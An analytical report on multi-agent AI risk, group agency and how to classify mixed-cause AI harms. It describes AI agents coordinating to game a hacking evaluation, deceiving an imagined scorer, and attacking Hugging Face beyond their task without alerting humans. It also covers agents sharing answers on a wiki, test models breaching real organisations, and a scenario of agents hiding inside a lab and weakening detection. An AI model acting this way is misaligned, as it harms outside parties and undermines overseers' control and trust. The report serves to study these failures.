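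Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In the same study, the correlation between different models was about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also notes that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Buyers who judge their protection by the number of suppliers they use may therefore overestimate it.

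*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as possible reasons. But these figures probably overstate the models' shared flaws, because surprising events make even good forecasters wrong together. If three people each have sound reasons to give an event a 90 percent chance and it doesn't happen, all three make the same error.

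Variety also has a drawback. In the driving experiment, models with identical training nearly always cleared a path for the ambulance, while models with different training usually didn't. Similarity helps systems that have to coordinate, such as cars on one road, even though it is a disadvantage in systems that check each other.

### From market crashes to catastrophes

These cases show that a group of systems can do harm without any of them malfunctioning, and that people may be too slow to step in. They are much weaker evidence that such harm could become a catastrophe. In the flash crash, prices recovered within 36 minutes of the start of the fund's sale, and exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades. High petrol prices cost drivers money, but regulators have years to respond.

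A comparable failure would be far more dangerous if the damage were physical and nobody could pause the system. A grid operator can't undo the damage to a burnt-out transformer the way an exchange can cancel a trade. The operator would also need spare capacity from elsewhere, which might not exist if every region relied on the same faulty model. But engineers who build power grids and weapons know that parts fail, and they may be more cautious than traders about giving fast programs full control.

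A short, fast failure could kill the most people in a war. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation by Rivera and others (2024) in which AI agents ran eight countries. All five language models tested escalated conflicts in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. Those models are now old, and the simulated governments had no generals who could refuse a model's advice. The simulation is a reason not to let such agents control weapons, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a real war would be.

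Hammond and colleagues write that most research on AI collusion is either speculative or confined to simple settings, and they knew of no case of chaotic behaviour among the leading AI systems of early 2025. The evidence is limited partly because developers test their systems in isolation, so few people have looked for failures that appear only when many systems interact.

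## Is a group of cooperating AI agents one agent or many?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the programs in the flash crash, these agents had a single owner, but no person told them to work together. The agency behind the attack was concentrated if they formed one agent and diffuse if they were many separate ones. Philosophers have long debated whether companies, courts and governments are each one agent or many.

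### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave an influential answer in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how things should be, and can act on its representations to achieve those goals. A group is an agent if it does all this as a group. A company, for example, can notice that its sales are falling, want them to rise, and cut its prices. People waiting at a bus stop are not an agent in this sense because, although they all want the bus to come, they have no plan as a group for getting it there.

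List and Pettit use a puzzle called the discursive dilemma to show why a group's beliefs can't simply be defined as whatever most of its members believe. Suppose three partners are considering opening a second restaurant. They vote on whether they can afford it (p), whether there are enough customers (q), and whether both are true (p and q).

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
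| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each partner's views are consistent, but the majority accepts p and accepts q while rejecting "p and q". A partnership that followed the majority on every question might sign a lease after the first two votes and cancel it after the third, so others could not rely on it in business.

The dilemma isn't rare. If each partner is equally likely to accept or reject each of p and q, and all these judgements are independent, it arises in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9 percent. In a very large group the figure approaches 25 percent, because a majority accepts p and a majority accepts q about a quarter of the time, while only about a quarter of the members accept both.

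In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it allows every consistent combination of individual opinions, counts all members equally, and settles every question in the same way, based only on members' opinions on that question. To act as an agent, a group must give up at least one of these conditions. The partners could vote only on p and q and accept whatever follows, but they would then be committed to "p and q" although two of the three reject it. Or they could stop counting members equally and let Anna decide everything.

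A group agent therefore needs some way to make its earlier judgements bind its later ones, even when most members would now prefer something else. Three copies of one AI model that always judged alike would never face the dilemma, but only because they would share a single opinion, so their consistency wouldn't show that they had organised themselves.

List (2021) compares group agents with AI systems. Both are non-human, pursue goals and can make a difference to the social world, and he tentatively argues that both might, under certain conditions, be morally responsible for what they do. In a group of AI agents, the question of responsibility arises for both the members and the group, since each may be an agent. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) limits the claim about groups to certain organised collectives, so a crowd of capable members wouldn't count as responsible just because its members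 do.

It may also be possible to explain cooperation without a group agent. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's view with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs adjust to each other at every step, and we can explain how they get it down without adding a third agent made up of both.

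### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest independent account of the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other within a week.

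OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test. Each had to break into a particular program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. On 8 July, an agent with one of these impossible tasks left a message asking other agents for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became a shared message board.

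The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct data for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the data. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data. Instead, they spent days on projects to fool this imagined scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects and seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked.

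One agent did much of the early organising, though others led the attack itself. It had the same task as the agent that started the board and received that agent's notes, but it had a far larger budget of computing time. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10 percent of all assignments during its active periods, with its share falling from about 20 percent on 9 July to 5 percent on 11 July. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

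Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the rest. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to try experiments that might end their runs. When one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment for two hours, another agent told it to honour its commitment because the results would "save hundreds", and the volunteer appears to have agreed.

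Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed it on the board. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this in its reasoning, then added that its task was impossible and wrote, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and stayed out. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

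The attack faded after about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. All eleven agents identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they note. It also gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Some readers have objected that such an investigation isn't truly independent. The investigators believe their data included a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board, but at least 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications that the agents made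 as tests.

A more serious limit is that the three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the transcripts to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that supplied about 5 percent of the agents involved. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents were coordinated. The other 95 percent came from an internal research model that OpenAI had since withdrawn, so the investigators couldn't run new experiments on it.

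### An earlier case on a wiki

OpenAI agents may have organised themselves before. Outside researchers have published a preliminary analysis of about 18,000 posts made on a little-used German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers attribute the posts to OpenAI partly because of the names the agents used and the internet addresses the posts came from. They think these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face.

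The agents seem to have had timed research tasks, usually with five questions each, and only a short time to answer each question after the first. Many had the same questions as agents that had already finished. They posted answers and warned each other what was coming, which let them prepare. They began by sharing useful links in late May 2026. From 16 June they cooperated openly, making about 13,000 edits in a week. The posts nearly stopped on 22 June, a day after people who appear to be OpenAI employees began visiting the pages.

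The researchers could see what the agents posted but not their reasoning, so the evidence about motives is weaker than in the Hugging Face case. The agents they describe resemble students passing notes in an exam, who share an interest in cheating but each want a good mark for themselves, and who don't need a leader or a plan. The wiki is therefore evidence that agents with similar tasks will readily help each other, but much weaker evidence that they are a single agent.

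### One agent, many copies or a crowd?

The Hugging Face agents come closer to meeting List and Pettit's conditions. The board gave them shared representations, and they revised some of these in response to evidence. When their virtual machines began to restart unexpectedly, they first blamed a shortage of memory, then dropped the theory as they found counterexamples. They shared the goal of fooling the scorer and acted on it through assignments, experiments and tools that different agents built for common use. Some treated the group as an authority. "We should obey collective", one agent reasoned before an experiment that could ruin its chances.

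It is less clear that the goal belonged to the group. GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found these reasons for joining. An agent could have more than one reason. The investigators didn't have time to check the results carefully.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
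| To gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Because of an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents or strengthen the group | 21 |

If these figures are roughly right, most of the agents acted because they saw a discovery that might give them something each already wanted, not because they were following orders. That makes the start of the attack look more like a gold rush than a military campaign, although coordinators divided up the work once it was under way.

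The self-sacrifice may have required only a little concern for others, though it seems like stronger evidence for a single agent. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of passing its own task, and can run an experiment that would eliminate that chance but raise each of 200 other agents' chances by one percentage point. It would lose 0.02 expected passes and the others would gain 2 in total, so it would volunteer even if it cared about each of them only a fiftieth as much as about itself. If its own chance were 50 percent, it would have to care about each of them more than a quarter as much as about itself.

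Many volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer in a forbidden way, and one reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one of these risky experiments cancelled its attempt just before finishing its task, because it thought the danger to its score was too great. Still, the agents weren't simply selfish. Wijk and colleagues didn't see them free-riding on others' work, and some built tools that were no use for their own tasks.

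Another explanation is that the agents acted alike because nearly all were copies of one model. They often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense, perhaps because the reader and the writer thought the same way. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes on the board, about five hours apart. If one copy is inclined to join an attack, most of the others probably will be too, so a participation rate of 90 percent needn't reflect any group decision. Researchers could test this explanation by adding more agents from other models and seeing whether they joined as readily.

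Similarity alone can't explain why these agents specialised, though, since identical agents in identical situations would all do the same thing. They had different tasks and budgets and had read different messages, and the early coordinator tried to stop them from duplicating each other's work. Reasoning alike may have made it easy for the copies to cooperate, but they still had to develop the division of labour through their messages.

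Coordination also often broke down. Agents could veto a proposal or ask others to hold off on an action, but some ignored these requests. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another reacted angrily when it found that someone had overwritten its work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them, but at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

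A few teams handled disagreement better. In one, only one agent was allowed to change an important shared file. When the file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, a teammate had a backup but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, restored the file. The owner later thanked it. This team let its earlier decisions bind its later ones, as List and Pettit require. In another case, an agent asked permission to email a researcher for access to data. A second agent vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first obeyed, although both were using systems they had no right to use.

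Nothing comparable seems to have bound all 1,200 agents. At its peak, the early coordinator issued only a fifth of the assignments, and others took over much of the organising as it became less active. The founder of the board was probably replaceable too, since a smaller board had already existed for five hours. A company can also replace its staff, but it has directors or an owner who can decide what it will do, whereas the agents had many managers and no one in charge of them.

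Treating the board as one agent or as many often leads to the same predictions. A single agent would have pursued any promising clue about the scorer, and so would hundreds of agents that each wanted the same clue. The predictions differ when members' interests conflict with the group's, and the evidence from those cases is mixed. The board is probably best described as a loose community of very similar agents, in which some small teams briefly met the conditions for being group agents. Its agency was more concentrated than that of the bidders in the blackout example, who had no common plan, but much less concentrated than an army's.

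### A step towards takeover, or persistence at a task?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. In a personal assessment, she called the incident far more severe than she had expected. Publicly known cheating six months earlier typically involved a single agent that altered a test or looked up an answer. She felt this incident was more than halfway from that kind of cheating to a full AI takeover.

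She thinks that within about six months, leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group might come to control how the company developed its next models. If governments and armies depended on those models by then, the group could seize power over them too.

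One reader replied that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description. On this view, the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and they talked to each other, hid information and influenced the scorer because it helped. The evidence about motives largely supports this. The agents mostly aimed their concealment at automated checks, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. Cotra accepts that they weren't trying hard to hide from humans, but she thinks they easily could have. Training may also explain some of the cooperation. One researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, though the investigators couldn't look into this.

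But persistence at a task isn't reassuring in itself. In Bostrom's paperclip example, the AI takes over the world only because it is trying to do its job. The reply has more bearing on how long such a group would last. These agents cooperated because they faced the same obstacle, and most would have had little reason to continue after finishing their tasks. A takeover would need a goal that lasted through many tasks and generations of agents. There are small signs that a group can continue after its original members are gone. Agents near the end of their runs passed on their notes, and after 13 July a new set of agents found the board and adopted its method of signing messages.

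Cotra's "more than halfway" is hard to assess because nobody knows the total distance. The incident shows a large increase in the scale of cooperation, but it provides little evidence about whether agents could keep a secret operation going for months while people were looking for it.

### Measuring whether a group works as one

Transcripts of the agents' reasoning are slow to read and easy to misinterpret. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for a statistical sign that a group is more than a collection of individuals. Ten agents each choose a whole number, and the total has to match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know the size of the group, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

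Identical agents do badly at this game. If the target is 100 and all ten guess 5, the total is 50, so they hear "too low" and all raise their guesses to 15, which makes 150. They can alternate between too low and too high for a long time. To succeed, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl tests for synergy, meaning information that the members provide together but not separately. One of his measures is

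S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)],

where V is the group's total error, Xₖ is the guess of agent k (measured from an equal share of the target), and I is the amount of information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. If S is positive, the state of the whole group predicts its future better than all the members' separate predictions added together.

A simpler game shows how the measure works. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and V records whether their choices differ. V keeps the same value in the next round. Either choice alone gives no information about V, but V's current value fully determines its next value, so S is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Suppose instead that ten copies of an agent always make the same random choice, V is that choice, and V again keeps its value. V's current value still gives one bit of information about its next value,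 but so does each copy's choice, so S is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. The measure therefore separates complementary roles from agreement. But it can miss synergy when members share much of the same information, so a negative score doesn't prove that a group has none.

The main experiment used 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. A third of the groups received only the rules, a third also received invented personalities, and the rest received the rules, personalities and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Riedl found signs of synergy in all three conditions. But the current guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the group's next error only when agents were told to think about others. Agents in that condition also differed most consistently from one another, as they would if they had taken on separate roles.

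The three conditions had similar success rates, so better coordination didn't clearly bring more success. Across the groups, synergy and agreement together predicted success, but neither did alone. This fits the game, in which agents have to pursue the same target while responding to it in different ways. Most of the other models tested gave similar results, although a small one usually kept swinging back and forth.

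The evidence is stronger for groups on average than for any one group. On the measure above, the combined result was highly significant, but only about 3.5 percent of groups reached the usual threshold for statistical significance on their own, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance. The study also used only one simple task and models that are now well behind the best.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use tests of this kind before claiming that a group of AI agents is more than the sum of its parts. Its evidence on cooperating agents comes from Riedl's experiment. Applying the method to the Hugging Face agents would be much harder, because they exchanged text and files instead of numbers and had no single error they were all trying to reduce.

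Even a high synergy score wouldn't settle whether the group was one agent. Riedl points out that synergy also arises in very simple systems and doesn't imply sophisticated thought or consciousness. It doesn't imply a common goal either. The joint behaviour of traders in a market may predict the next price far better than any one trader's behaviour does, even though each is trying to profit at the others' expense.

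## How should cases with mixed causes be classified?

Many AI disasters would have more than one kind of cause. An AI secretly loyal to a plotter, for example, would be misaligned from the point of view of the army that bought it, but aligned from the plotter's. Anyone who counts or compares risks has to decide how to classify such cases.

### Two faults that need each other

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His business will thrive if he buys it and struggle if he doesn't. Bob suspects that if firms keep buying such systems, AI will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as companies buy petrol vehicles even when their staff expect climate change to be a catastrophe. The systems' only goal is for certain businesses to succeed on paper, and they eventually use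 all the resources in the universe to pursue it.

Grace defines misuse as a bad outcome that the people involved wanted, misalignment as one that the AI wanted but its makers did not, and accident as one caused by error, against the wishes of those in power. Bob's story has elements of all three. He chose the outcome knowingly, the AI had strange values of its own, and the legislators may have left the choice to him by mistake. Grace considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

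The old labels arguably still work, because fixing either the AI's values or Bob's choice would have saved the future. But the harm can't be divided between the labels, because either fix would have prevented all of it. If each label were credited with the harm it could prevent, the total would be 200 percent.

Another reader doubted that Bob had much choice. If other firms will use the AI whatever he does, he is only choosing whether his own business survives until the takeover, and he might gladly sign a ban that bound everyone. Suppose 900 firms buy the system and 600 would have been enough for the takeover. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, Bob's degree of responsibility is 1/301, because 300 other firms would have to decide not to buy before his decision mattered. If one developer supplied all the systems and could have given them better values, its degree of responsibility is 1.

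### Dangers that people know about and ignore

Bob foresaw the harm without wanting it. Krueger (2023) argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk) that neither "accident" nor "misuse" suits such cases. "Misuse" suggests a supervillain, and "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming. Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but he thinks most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

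Rohin Shah answered that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the crashes of its 737 MAX. To him, "structural" sounds more like saying that nobody was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but he worried that people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

Steven Byrnes, another participant in the discussion, wanted to keep some term for an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on. He finds that newcomers often assume the warnings are about people who want AI to kill everyone, even though he repeatedly tells them otherwise. He also thought that an accident could be someone's fault, as when a driver closes his eyes on a dare and crashes into a shop.

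Byrnes came to agree that dividing the risks into accident and misuse works poorly. If two countries' AI systems fight a war as instructed and everyone dies in the crossfire, the systems have done what their designers wanted, yet neither country was necessarily malicious. Krueger replied that the designers hardly intended everyone to die.

Much of this disagreement is about what "accident" implies, which is harder to settle than what the people responsible knew. A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests borrowing five grades of culpability from the law. The last column applies them to a grid company whose AI agent cuts off a city's power.

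| Grade | State of mind | The grid company |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | Wanted a blackout |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect | Knew the agent would cause a blackout, but wanted the savings |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of harm | Ignored its engineers' warnings |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance | Skipped a routine test that would have revealed the problem |
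| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | Ran every known test and found nothing |

These grades cover the cases between misuse and accident, but they describe people's minds and leave out the AI's goals. Rob Bensinger, who also commented on Krueger's post, saw a practical drawback in terms like "recklessness", which is that a researcher may find no reckless feelings in themselves and decide the warning is about someone else.

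### The Uber crash

Several people can contribute to one death, each with a different grade. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, writing nine months before the official investigation ended, emphasised the career and market pressures on engineers who had turned off the emergency brake. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, describes a longer chain of causes.

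The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each switch erased the record of her movements, so the car couldn't predict where she was going. The commentators who first blamed its vision system were therefore partly right.

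The car detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if that could no longer prevent a collision. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the companies considered the two incompatible. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

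Uber relied on a human operator to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in its test cars and rarely checked how the remaining one behaved. Arizona did not require companies to pass a safety review before testing.

The NTSB gives technical reasons for the missing brakes, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to careers and competition. Both accounts could be true, since engineers may worry more about false alarms when their boss is thinking of closing their unit. But radar interference and competing brake commands would have been problems even for a team under no pressure.

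The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. However, Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reports that the NTSB's chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company. NACTO's *NTSB finds inadequate safeguards in place for self driving vehicle testing*, a statement from an association of city transport officials, praises the agency for focusing on systemic causes, while the website Visual Expert criticises it for blaming the operator.

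The operator comes first because she was the last person who could have acted, and watching the road was her job. Asking what would have prevented the death doesn't single her out. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and Volvo's simulations suggest much the same about its brakes.

### Races that end with one winner

The agency behind a disaster can also become more concentrated over time. Krueger points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that a single AI could take over, tells stories that rely on races in which teams cut corners.

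Suppose five companies are racing to build the first superintelligent AI, and whichever wins has a 30 percent chance of producing a takeover, by its AI or by its chief executive. While the companies are evenly matched, shutting one down leaves the danger at 30 percent, because another will win instead. If one company is far ahead, shutting it down removes the immediate danger, though the others may catch up later.

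The risk is therefore structural early in the story, but by the end it comes mainly from one company or its AI. Classifying each stage separately is more accurate than classifying the whole story by its first or last step, which would miss the takeover or the race, respectively.

Agency can also spread out. One company's decision to put a dangerous model online may leave thousands of people able to misuse it.

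### Breaches during safety tests

A set of breaches in 2026 combined several of these problems. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, tests AI models' hacking skills in a closed environment of invented companies. Some of its tests had a working internet connection by mistake, and models from several developers entered real organisations' systems.

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems. Meta announced a similar breach in August, and in September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular then described these breaches, and others disclosed by OpenAI, as parts of the same issue. Constantin writes that four laboratories losing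 control of four models would be a story about what AI can do, whereas one faulty test environment is a story about managing suppliers.

One error by a shared supplier can affect all its customers at once, much as one flaw affects every copy of a model. The number of companies involved is therefore weak evidence that the models were hard to control.

The supplier wasn't the only contributor, though. Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing* reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by the tester. But Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic described a misunderstanding with its testing partner, which either of them might have cleared up. Detection was also slow. Anthropic found its breaches by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and began looking only after OpenAI had disclosed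 the attack on Hugging Face. Google heard about its May breaches from Irregular in late July.

The models' own contribution is harder to judge. OpenAI said its models had been told they were in a simulation, and Constantin argues that a model that attacks aggressively in what it takes to be an exercise is doing what it was asked to do. Yet the open connection can't fully explain what each model did. Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's three models each took a different approach. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* reports Google's claim that Gemini stopped each time it identified a company as real, though Google has an interest in saying so.

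Competition may have contributed too, since a developer rushing to release a model has less time to check a contractor's work. This is only a guess, because the companies described a misunderstanding and a misconfiguration, and neither shows that anyone was short of time.

| Change | What it would probably have prevented |
|---|---|
| Irregular cuts its tests off from the internet | All of these breaches |
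| A developer checks the connection before each test | The breaches by its own models |
| Irregular gives its invented companies names that no real firm uses | One of Google's three breaches |
| A model makes sure that a target is part of the test before entering | Most of the breaches, if it could tell in time |
| Staff monitor the tests as they run | Later breaches, but perhaps not the first |
| Developers take more time over testing | Unknown |

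Anthropic's planned changes include stronger containment, more monitoring and closer oversight of outside testers, according to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing*. These three changes correspond to the first, second and fifth rows.

### One label or several?

An analyst could record the breaches under a single label, which would make them easier to count. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry that doesn't represent the organisation's official view, calls Anthropic's case a malfunction. But the failure was in the test environment, and the models were very good at breaking in.

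Giving each case a single label also requires a rule for mixed cases. Bensinger suggested that if someone tries to become a dictator and loses control of his AI, the case should count as an accident, because his aims make no difference once he can't achieve them. That rule works for predicting what the AI will do, but it leaves out the would-be dictator, whose arrest would also have prevented the disaster.

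A reader of Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022) used a different criterion to classify permanent authoritarian rule, which could count either as misuse of AI or as an older danger that AI makes worse. The reader chose misuse because permanent authoritarian rule seemed implausible without AI.

The rule for giving mixed cases a single label can change the totals considerably. Suppose that out of 100 cases, 40 are purely misuse, 40 are purely misalignment, and 20 are both. Counting the mixed cases as misuse puts misuse ahead 60 to 40, and counting them as misalignment reverses the result. Single labels therefore suit yearly counts, provided that the publisher states the rule and applies it consistently.

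Analysts could instead label each case by its main cause. Sam Clarke considered this in a later comment on the piece he wrote with Jess Whittlestone. He wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a case misuse if it is mostly due to malice, an accident if mostly due to incompetence, and structural if mostly due to incentives, but he found it unclear what "mostly" means. Naming a main cause is still useful when someone has to decide what to fix first. For the test breaches, the first fix would be closing the internet connection, which would have prevented them all.

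Giving a case several labels avoids having to choose between them. Clarke and Whittlestone follow Zwetsloot and Dafoe in treating structure as a perspective, so the Uber crash can be both an accident and structural. If researchers under pressure to publish release a model that others use to spread misinformation, the case is both misuse and structural. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, and the question should instead be how far better incentives would reduce a particular risk. Krueger recommends their piece as a primer but says that the large majority of AI risk is structural.

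Multiple labels work well in a database, because someone searching for either cause will find the case. But they don't record how much each cause mattered. In the example of 100 cases, misuse and misalignment would each account for 60 percent, for a total of 120 percent.

Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a risk by its position on seven dimensions. The test breaches might have the following positions.

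| Dimension | Question | The test breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did anyone intend the harm? | No |
| Competency | Did the AI succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted? | It succeeded |
| Entity | Did humans, AI or both cause it? | Both |
| Polarity | Did it involve one agent or several? | One in each breach |
| Linearity | Was there a direct path to the harm, or feedback and complex interactions? | Mostly direct |
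| Reach | Did it affect only those involved, or outsiders too? | Outsiders |
| Order | Was it a first effect or a consequence of earlier effects? | A first effect |

The main advantage of Chin's method is that it matches each answer to possible safeguards. For example, it pairs intentional harm with checks on who is using a model, and harm from several agents with a map of how they interact. This makes the method useful for planning, including for dangers that haven't occurred yet.

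Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective. If two analysts agree on each dimension 90 percent of the time, and agreement on one dimension is independent of agreement on the others, they will agree on all seven only 48 percent of the time. Chin writes that competency varies in cases of gradual loss of control, but lists them as competent in the summary table. The paper also describes the reach of biological attacks as confined to those directly involved, although most victims would be outsiders. The intent dimension has only two values, so a company that ignores its engineers' warnings gets the same entry as one that ran every test.

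Chin's example of a mixed case is a race between countries that leads an authoritarian regime to use AI to attack another country's autonomous weapons. The race involves many actors, none of whom wants a catastrophe, but the attack is one regime's deliberate choice. Separate profiles for the race and the attack would preserve this difference, which a single profile would blur, and would show where agency became concentrated.

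## What does the classification change about prevention and responsibility?

### How experts rank the dangers

Governments and companies can't tackle every AI risk at once. To help them choose, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 types of risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and read each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

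For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030). They did this once for a world that carries on as before and once for a world where governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity, with an added column for who acts.

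| Risk | Who acts | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | With cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Attackers, a misaligned AI, or no one on purpose | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Many developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People who use AI deliberately | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | The few who own powerful AI | 18.0% | 11% |
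| False information | AI systems, by mistake | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores run only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so the order means little. It matters more that the list includes both concentrated and diffuse agency, and that neither clearly comes first. Competition shows the largest proportional fall between the two columns, even though it arises because people fail to cooperate. The second scenario assumes that organisations and governments do make an effort, so it leaves out much of what makes a race hard to stop.

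The percentages are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than experienced forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. A loss of $100 billion is also much less severe than extinction. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions of catastrophe produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030.

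Experts were already divided in 2021, when Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey asking researchers in AI safety and governance which scenarios were most likely to end in an existential catastrophe. The 75 who replied disagreed widely, and most were unsure of their own answers. In the Delphi study, each expert could name three top concerns, and even the most common, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 percent of the lists.

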